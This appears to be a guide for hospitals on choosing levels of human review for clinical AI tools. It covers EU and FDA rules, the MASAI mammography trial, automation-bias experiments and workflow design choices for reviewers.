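Delay does harm when existing care is failing, the tool has helped similar patients, the clinic could withdraw it quickly, and nobody is using the delay to learn. In the example, at the lower harm rate, each month of delay leads to a net six additional bad outcomes. A committee can easily overlook them, because a patient whose diagnosis the clinic missed doesn't know that a tool might have caught it, and so doesn't complain. Demanding certainty about rare harms can also mean never adopting the tool, since a single clinic will never see 100,000 patients in a trial.

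For a network like Penda, with few physicians, a cheap tool and no serious harm traced to it so far, going ahead while measuring harm closely seems more reasonable than waiting for a much larger trial. A well-staffed hospital in a rich country has less to gain from the same tool, and the trial's researchers say that whether the results carry over there still needs testing. Such a hospital can check first, as long as it decides in advance what it wants to find out, who will do the work and when it will stop waiting.

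## Deciding how much human review each use needs

A hospital that adopts an AI tool must still decide how much of the tool's output people will read. Under full review, someone checks every output before it affects care (usually called a human in the loop). Under sampled review, the AI acts first, and people read a share of its outputs afterwards and handle any cases it refers to them (a human on the loop). Under autonomy, nobody routinely reads individual outputs, and the hospital relies on automatic checks, complaints and error counts.

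The people who would review AI output are already short of time, and their review doesn't always improve the result, so reviewing everything in full may not be as safe as it sounds.

### A procedure for choosing the level

The hospital should choose a level for each kind of output, because one product may draft both a reminder about an eye test and a reply to someone with chest pain. For each kind, it can start from full review and ask four questions:

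1. How severe is the worst realistic error, and can anyone reverse it? If an error could kill or permanently injure a patient, full review stays unless a good trial has shown that less is safe.
2. How quickly would someone notice? A patient whose reminder gives a Sunday appointment will probably ring the clinic. Nobody rings about a tumour that the software missed.
3. How often is the AI wrong on this hospital's own patients? Until the hospital has counted, full review stays.
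4. Does a reviewer improve the result? The hospital compares the errors that remain after review with the errors the AI makes alone.

A use can move to sampled review if its local error rate is low, its errors are easy to reverse, and someone would notice them quickly. It can move to autonomy once months of samples have turned up few errors that the automatic checks missed.

The local count matters because a tool can work well in one hospital and fail in another. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise features of the hospital where its developers trained it. An average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tool does badly. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite X-ray classifiers that were trained on patients of mixed ages and raised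 far too many false alarms on children's wrists. Toma and Yusupov suggest running a second algorithm that flags patients unlike those in the training data. A hospital could fully review the flagged cases and review a sample of the rest.

A hospital can decide how large a sample of messages to review by asking how many patients could receive a given error without serious harm. If the answer is none, sampling is the wrong level of review. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers read a random 5% of a clinic's messages and recognise any fault they see. On average, 20 faulty messages will have gone out by the time they read one. With a 1% sample, the number is 100. These averages are the same whether the fault affects one message in 100 or one in 1,000, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but also reaches fewer patients each week.

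The fourth question also needs some arithmetic, because reviewers introduce errors as well as removing them. Suppose an AI gets 50 outputs in 1,000 wrong. Its reviewers have a catch rate of 60% (the share of wrong outputs that they reject or correct), but they also spoil 1% of the correct outputs. Review removes 30 errors and adds about 10, so roughly 30 remain. Now suppose a better model gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong. The same reviewers remove 6 errors and add about 10, leaving 14, which is worse than the AI alone. In general, review lowers the number of errors only if

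error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs spoiled.

With these invented figures, the break-even point is about 16 wrong outputs per 1,000. The formula gives all errors equal weight, so a reviewer who reliably catches the dangerous ones may be worth keeping even when the error rate is well below that.

A poor result on the fourth question doesn't by itself justify letting the AI act without review. The reviewers may have too little time or information, which the hospital may be able to fix. If it can't, it can narrow the use or stop using the tool. It should remove the reviewers only if it would accept the AI's error rate with nobody checking.

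### The legal minimum in Europe

The EU AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer", and it gives both of them oversight duties. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that clinical AI automatically counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's assessment. That covers class IIa and above under the EU's device rules. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can understand, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system. These measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

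Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, quote the requirement that these people have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the test of knowledge, time, authority and practical means, but it doesn't mention time. A hospital that gives a qualified doctor ten seconds per scan would have to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

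On these accounts, neither article requires a person to approve each output. Shojaei and colleagues analyse a prostate MRI system whose result becomes the final diagnosis when it rates a scan as clear with high confidence, while radiologists read the rest. They treat the system as high-risk and subject to oversight duties, but not as forbidden. They also found little guidance on what human oversight should involve. The Act therefore seems to allow hospitals to review only a sample of outputs, but a hospital that relied on this would want its own legal advice.

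The Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set the two postponed dates for these duties. The date for uses listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, is 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which the law firm CMS says include medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The August 2026 deadline in Dennstädt and colleagues' guide is out of date because the guide came out a month before the change.

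Systems that reach the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A private hospital could buy a scan reader in July 2028 and use it for years without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so public hospitals should check whether this deadline applies to theirs. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Developers and hospitals now have to take measures that support staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Article 26 separately sets a stricter duty on overseers' competence.

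### What FDA asks in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that supports medical decisions as a device unless it meets four criteria, explained in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG. It must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

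To meet the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. A kidney specialist who sees treatment options next to the guideline and the patient's test results can check whether the options match both.

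FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. In FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can be exempt from enforcement of the device rules, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, so developers still face some uncertainty.

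The guidance is nonbinding and is meant to help developers determine which products FDA will regulate. It doesn't set a level of review for hospitals. Software that fails the last criterion can still be sold, but FDA oversees it as a device. If software meets all four criteria, it avoids that oversight on the assumption that a professional can check it. A hospital told that a product is "not a device" should therefore do more of its own checking, since FDA may not have examined it.

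Independent review of the basis for a tool's output is also a hard standard to meet when the model is opaque. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, argue that a tool nobody can explain may still be acceptable if professionals can justify relying on it, much as they prescribe medicines without fully understanding how they work. They accept that explanations still help with audits and legal accountability. For an opaque tool, the justification has to come mostly from good results in similar patients.

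### Does the reviewer improve the result?

Health informatics has long assumed that a person with a computer will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, May 2026) challenges this assumption, citing complex reasoning tasks where AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI.

Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise the main trials. In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomised doctors to diagnose cases with GPT-4 or with only conventional resources. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although it did well when the researchers ran it alone. The result for GPT-4 alone was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. In 2025, a second trial by Goh's team tested decisions about patient care. Doctors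 with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues (2026) tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. Both approaches improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources. But again, doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

The later trials give some reason to think that AI can help doctors. But a hospital choosing a level of review needs to know whether doctors help the AI. The trials showed no clear advantage from this, though that doesn't prove doctors add nothing.

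The cases were also vignettes, or written descriptions of patients. Someone had already talked to the patient, done an examination and decided which facts to record. Bokov and colleagues cite a study of 2,400 real cases by Hager and colleagues (2024), which tested gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and following guidelines as well as diagnosis. It found that accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee adequate performance on the other tasks. A doctor working from a vignette also can't catch errors that could be noticed at the bedside, such as a drug list that belongs to another patient or reassuring results for someone who looks very ill.

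Many participants in vignette studies had never used advanced generative AI, according to the *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article, so practice might improve their results. But doctors probably perform better in these studies than they would on a busy ward, because nobody interrupts them and they know that researchers are watching. The studies could therefore underestimate or overestimate what a reviewer adds on a ward.

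There is less evidence from live care, and it isn't especially reassuring. In the Kenyan primary-care trial, the reviewing physicians thought most of the clinicians' decisions about the most serious alerts were unjustified. But the trial had no group in which the AI acted alone, so it can't show whether patients would have done better without the clinicians' judgment. The *BMJ Digital Health & AI* article calls for studies in live clinical settings. A hospital can run a small study of its own by comparing the AI's original outputs with the reviewed ones.

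### Price's case for relying less on clinicians

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem lies in the job itself. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he writes that someone can check medical AI centrally, for instance at the FDA; locally, in the hospital that installs it; or at the bedside, where a clinician decides about one patient. Local checks need staff and expertise that many small hospitals lack, so much of the work falls to the clinician.

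Price argues that clinicians are poorly equipped to oversee AI. According to The Regulatory Review's account, many know little about how AI fails, and they often miss flawed or biased models even with explanatory tools. Medical schools can teach them how AI fails, but Price expects automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it) to persist. Rushed clinics also leave little time for careful checking.

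For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and monitoring to support them. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI as a tool that can work with minimal oversight, including in places with few specialists. Experts would then audit random samples. Patients without access to a specialist could benefit most, because a tool that needs a specialist to check it is little use to them.

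Toma and Yusupov take the opposite view, though not in reply to Price. They argue that AI is reliable on common cases and fails on rare ones, so automating routine work would leave clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses and without the routine practice that maintains their skills. They estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, and the devices that regulators have cleared so far provide less than 1% of that coverage.

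The estimate has little bearing on whether a particular tool needs a reviewer, since a hospital can let software send reminders without automating all of medicine. The point about rare cases is stronger, but it supports sending unusual cases to a clinician more than having a clinician read everything, because someone who has just approved 400 ordinary outputs is less likely to notice an unusual one. The loss of skill is a real harm, and a hospital should consider it before taking routine cases away from clinicians.

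Price's short-term proposal seems right, and hospitals can act on it now. Looking at the scan and recording an opinion before opening the AI result is a clear role that a clinician can carry out, unlike "checking the AI". The long-term proposal depends on testing that mostly doesn't exist yet. Few AI devices have been tested in published randomised trials, and removing the bedside check before the central checks improve would leave some patients with neither. Price's argument is much more persuasive where the testing exists, as in mammography.

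### A tested reduction in mammography

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular breast screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely reduce the radiologists' reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

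In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. A person still read every scan, so MASAI tested removing the second reader but not both.

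Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 88% of the AI group's scans had one reader.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. They include the cancers that screening missed. These are the results from Gommers and colleagues and Lund University:

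| | AI-supported | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's headline, "fewer missed cancer cases", overstates the result. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and they only just could. An 18% higher rate would mean about 3 extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. In this trial, using the software to remove most second readings was therefore probably not much worse than keeping them, and may have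 been better.

The figures in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra ones would not have been noticed within two years. Lund University describes them as mostly small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may well have helped those women, but some might never have caused trouble. Later screening rounds would help to distinguish cancers that AI merely found early from those that would never have caused trouble, because the ones found early should be missing from the next round.

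MASAI can't separate the effect of choosing which scans get a second reader from the effect of marking suspicious areas. A hospital that uses the software only to choose which scans get a second reader hasn't adopted the arrangement the trial tested. The tested version is at least four years old, and later versions may behave differently. Kristina Lång, who led the study, called starting "a rather low bar" that mainly involves connecting the software to existing IT systems. That may be true of installation, but a hospital with different scanners or patients still has to find out whether the scores mean the same thing there.

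### Four uses

Once a hospital has counted the AI's errors on its own patients, the procedure gives these starting levels of human review for four common uses. The levels are judgments, and only the one for cancer screening is based on a large trial that tested it.

| Use | Worst realistic error | Who would notice | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted appointment reminder | Missed visit, or private details sent to the wrong person | Usually the patient, within days | Sampled review, later autonomy with automatic checks |
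| Ambient scribe note | Wrong drug, dose or allergy in the record | Perhaps nobody until another clinician relies on it | Full review |
| Sepsis alert | Late treatment and death | Bedside staff, if they are looking | Full review of alerts, plus a search for missed cases |
| Cancer screening read | Missed cancer | Often nobody for months or years | One radiologist for every scan, two for the highest risk |

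Dennstädt and colleagues put AI appointment scheduling in the AI Act's minimal-risk category, which carries no specific legal requirements. Staff would need about 56 hours a month to read 10,000 reminders at 20 seconds each, and a simple program that compares each date and phone number with the booking system would probably catch more errors. The hospital should start by reviewing a sample of reminders while it measures how well that program works, and send reminders without human review only if months of samples show that the program misses few errors. It should also compare the number of reminders sent with the number of bookings, because a patient who never receives a reminder can't report it. If a reminder tells the patient to stop a blood thinner before a procedure, it is medical advice and a clinician should read it. A message that names an HIV clinic can do lasting damage if it goes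 to the wrong number, so automatic reminders should leave such details out.

An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its errors are easy to fix on the day, but much harder once other clinicians have copied them into letters and prescriptions. Only the clinician who was in the room can check the draft against their memory of what the patient said. That memory fades, so the hospital should expect the review before the next patient, or at least the same day. Omissions are harder to notice than invented details, because a note that leaves out chest pain can still read well. Where patients agree to recording, a second person can compare a sample of signed notes with the audio. A scribe's legal status depends largely on the purpose its developer states. If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis, the hospital should assess the suggestion as a separate use.

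A sepsis alert warns that a patient may be developing a life-threatening response to infection. It should reach the bedside without anyone's approval, because waiting for approval would take time. The clinician then provides the full review by examining the patient before treating. However, this review covers only patients the tool flags. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards develop sepsis, and the tool flags 14 of them along with 80 who don't have it. Staff would review 94 alerts, but no alert would prompt them to check the other six patients with sepsis. The hospital therefore has to keep its ordinary checks of pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and regularly review every sepsis case that had no alert. FDA's reasoning about time-critical decisions suggests that such a tool is a medical device, so an American hospital should ask the developer for evidence of FDA clearance.

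MASAI supports dropping the second reader for most screening mammograms, at least with similar software and a similar population. It does not support doing without a radiologist, or extending the arrangement to lung or prostate scans. A single clinic will struggle to confirm the result locally. If it screens 10,000 women a year, it can expect 16 to 18 interval cancers, and a rate 20% higher would add about 3 or 4, too few to distinguish from chance. It can check sooner whether the AI gives its top score to about the expected share of women, and whether radiologists recall and diagnose as many women as before. If any of these figures changes sharply, the clinic should restore double reading while it finds out why.

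The same questions apply to other uses. For example, renewing a prescription without prior human review might be reasonable for a stable patient on a skin cream, but much harder to justify for a drug whose dose depends on recent blood tests.

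## Designing a review that catches errors

A hospital that has a person review an AI's output must also decide what the reviewer sees first, what else is on the screen, and what happens when the reviewer and the AI disagree. These decisions mainly have to address automation bias, in which reviewers miss what the AI did not flag or accept what it got wrong.

### How automation bias works

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reviews chest X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool has been right 97 times out of 100 over the past month, and the radiologist has learned that checking rarely changes anything. Because the next image opens with a mark already on it, the radiologist starts from the tool's answer and looks for signs that would confirm it. The shadow inside the mark looks a bit like a tumour, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing requires a written reason, so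 the radiologist accepts the tool's incorrect finding.

Later, the tool marks nothing on an X-ray that shows a small tumour behind the collarbone. The radiologist sees nothing obvious and moves on sooner than usual, because X-rays the tool left unmarked have nearly always been clean.

Reviewers make errors of commission when they accept a wrong output, and errors of omission when they miss something because the AI did not flag it. A convenient "reject" button may prevent some errors of commission, but it does not help a reviewer notice a tumour behind the collarbone that the AI did not flag, because there is no output to reject.

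Reviewers can make either error without being lazy. Trusting a tool that is right 97% of the time is sensible on average, but the reviewer is there to catch the other 3%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. Because the bias also applies to human advice, telling staff to distrust computers is unlikely to be enough.

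### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

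| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), even very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, assigned mammograms the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a real clinic could lead to unnecessary tests.

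These drops probably overstate the harm. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20.

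Sánchez also points out that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a tool in clinical use would make. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. Radiologists who notice several bad suggestions may become suspicious, so a tool that errs once in 200 scans might mislead them more easily. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but a hospital can't use the percentages to predict how its own reviewers will do.

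*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that did include readings without AI. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had wrongly marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Moderately experienced readers did so in 14 readings with the AI and 18 without it, and very experienced readers in 19 either way. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, but 30 readings per group are too few to base a workflow on.

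### What the AI leaves unmarked

Most experiments on automation bias test the effect of wrong advice, but Sánchez describes one that tested the effect of missing advice. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and more briefly at cancers the AI hadn't marked. This suggests that part of the problem was how readers searched the image, before they judged anything suspicious. Asking reviewers to think harder about the AI's output wouldn't correct that, because they need to look at the parts of the image where the AI gave no output.

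Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a screening clinic would see. Gains elsewhere can also outweigh the loss. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found more cancers overall, even though the software must have missed some. But to find these errors, as with sepsis alerts, a hospital has to check the cases the AI did not flag.

### Citations that make a wrong answer convincing

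Language models complicate review further because they can give reasons and references with their answers. People usually hope that a reviewer who can see the source will check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what doctors do with the sources in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks for relevant passages, and a language model then answers from those passages and cites them. The version in the experiment used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. For each question, the physician:

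1. answered alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited;
3. judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer;
4. kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Only one of the 46 did worse with CORA than alone.

An average like this can hide a reviewer who copies the AI, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures of reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they started out wrong and CORA was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their original answer when they started out right and CORA was wrong. A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both, while someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changed an answer would score the reverse.

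The physicians scored 64.3% for AI reliance (110 of 171 decisions) and 64.6% for self-reliance (31 of 48). They were clearly doing more than copying. But the results looked very different when the researchers separated the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Starting position | Desired outcome | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
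|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it when the wrong advice they received seemed unsupported. When a citation seemed to support the wrong advice, they abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

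Those two percentages are based on only 25 and 23 decisions. If three more of the 23 physicians' answers had stayed the same, the lower percentage would have been 47.8% instead of 34.8%. But the plausible ranges, 79% to 100% for the higher percentage and 17% to 53% for the lower, don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because without a convincing citation, physicians rejected most of CORA's right answers too (33 of 50). They generally kept their original answer, whether or not it was correct. Trusting the citations was a fairly good policy on average. Across the disagreements in the table, physicians ended up right in 101 of 144 decisions when a citation seemed supportive and in 40 of 75 when none did.

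The researchers' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions and wrong in 92. Physicians' accuracy rose from about 73% to 90% when CORA was right, but fell from about 52% to 34% when it was wrong, and those wrong answers are the ones a reviewer is there to catch. No passage can prove a wrong answer, so the citations for these answers must have looked relevant without settling the question. A passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug and still leave out the fact that matters.

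The design limits what the study can show about causes. Each physician answered first alone and then with CORA. This within-subject design removes differences between physicians, but nobody got a second look at the question without CORA, so some of the 11.8-point gain may come from simply thinking again. No physician saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show that the citations changed anyone's mind. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing the answer, and someone already partly persuaded by an answer may judge its citations more generously. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations.

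### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

Developers and regulators often propose explanations as a remedy for automation bias. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of this remedy with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. The researchers randomised them to see AI predictions alone or with image-based explanations, and used a systematically biased model for half of the cases with AI.

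Without AI, clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The explanations therefore recovered about 2 points of the loss, with a plausible range from 3 points worse to 7 points better. They may have helped modestly, but they clearly didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour said researchers still have a lot to do to develop better explanation tools.

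Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model, have a similar record. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap-style explanation. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians also need to know whether the model interpreted the highlighted areas correctly, which a heatmap does not show.

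Language models can explain their answers in words, and the format of the explanation may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups and had each radiologist diagnose 20 published cases. The first group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

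Radiologists were most accurate when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning. Their accuracy was 12.2 points higher than without AI, 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the AI's errors.

The study's figures only partly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have made errors easier to catch. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 94.0% of cases, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%). They may have been judging whether the diagnosis fitted the image, without checking the reasoning closely.

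GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, at 80%, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning could therefore come from better advice. It had no significant benefit when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but that comparison leaves out many of the cases where AI advice makes the most difference.

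When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others. The comparison between formats isn't exact, because GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a list of possibilities is a cautious way to present uncertain advice.

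### A copilot in simulated consultations

In most of these experiments, someone had already collected the facts, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens while a doctor questions a patient and keeps updating its suggested diagnoses on the screen. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the paper lists its maker, Medsys AI, among the authors' affiliations.

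Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, they included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. The improvement in the accuracy of the first diagnosis was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often doctors made the same mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with either a serious bias or none.

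The 40% is a reason to read other studies carefully. Doctors and AI often find the same cases hard and make the same mistakes independently, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong output hasn't necessarily deferred to it. These independent mistakes also limit what any workflow can achieve. A better screen can stop the AI from misleading a reviewer, but it won't help much with a case the reviewer would have got wrong alone.

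### Five design choices

A hospital can use this evidence when it configures a tool or negotiates with a developer, though some choices are much better supported than others.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer records a view before seeing the output | The AI can't steer the first look | Time, and advice that may come too late to help | Indirect and mixed |
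| Source data appears beside the output | The reviewer can check the claim itself | A relevant-looking source can make a wrong answer convincing | Mixed |
| Accepting and rejecting take equal effort | Convenience no longer favours agreement | Correct outputs may take longer to approve | Reasoning, without a direct test |
| The AI abstains when unsure | Doubtful cases get a full human reading | More unaided work, and blanks that look like all-clears | Weak |
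| Reviewers can halt the tool | A repeated fault affects fewer patients | Slower work while the tool is off | Legal duty and past failures, without a trial |

**Recording a view first** is the only one of the five that directly addresses errors of omission, because the reviewer searches the whole image before a lack of AI findings can lead them to assume there is nothing to find. Sánchez recommends forming hypotheses before consulting the system, but presents the benefit as untested. Liu and colleagues describe a teaching method, DEFT-AI, that requires trainees to state their own reasoning before they see the AI's advice. The mock-jury study of radiologists suggests that recording a view first may also help the reviewer in court.

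Recording an answer first doesn't reliably protect against wrong advice, however. The CORA physicians all did this, and they still abandoned 15 right answers out of 23 when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. There is also a case for showing the advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both orders improved doctors' diagnoses. Recording a view first seems worth the time for images and other material where a reviewer might overlook something, but it is harder to justify for routine text. Doctors would save no time if they had to write a full note before reading the ambient scribe's draft, but they could jot down the drugs, doses and allergies first.

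Reviewers should also keep their own view out of the prompt when they consult a language model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 published cases, with or without a clinician's reasoning. When that reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models were less likely to include it in their own lists of possible diagnoses, by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some newer models barely changed. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" may get their own view back and mistake it for a second opinion.

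The most useful source data to show a reviewer is whatever could prove the AI's output wrong, such as the original image, last year's scan or the date of a blood test. A reviewer can compare a proposed dose with a kidney result in a few seconds. The AI's justification of its own answer is much weaker evidence, since it may contain the same error.

For cited text, Chanda and colleagues propose that systems indicate whether a passage proves the answer or only matches its subject, and require an explicit check before a reviewer changes an answer. One way to check is to ask the reviewer to select the sentence that proves the answer. If no sentence does, the citation shouldn't count. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it would take too long for every output, so it makes most sense when the reviewer is about to change a recorded answer.

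Thomas Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that displaying the system's confidence might help. Chanda and colleagues warn, however, that confidence scores and citations can affect how much people rely on an answer even when the scores or citations are inaccurate. A hospital should display a score only after checking that outputs marked "90% confident" are right about nine times in ten for its own patients.

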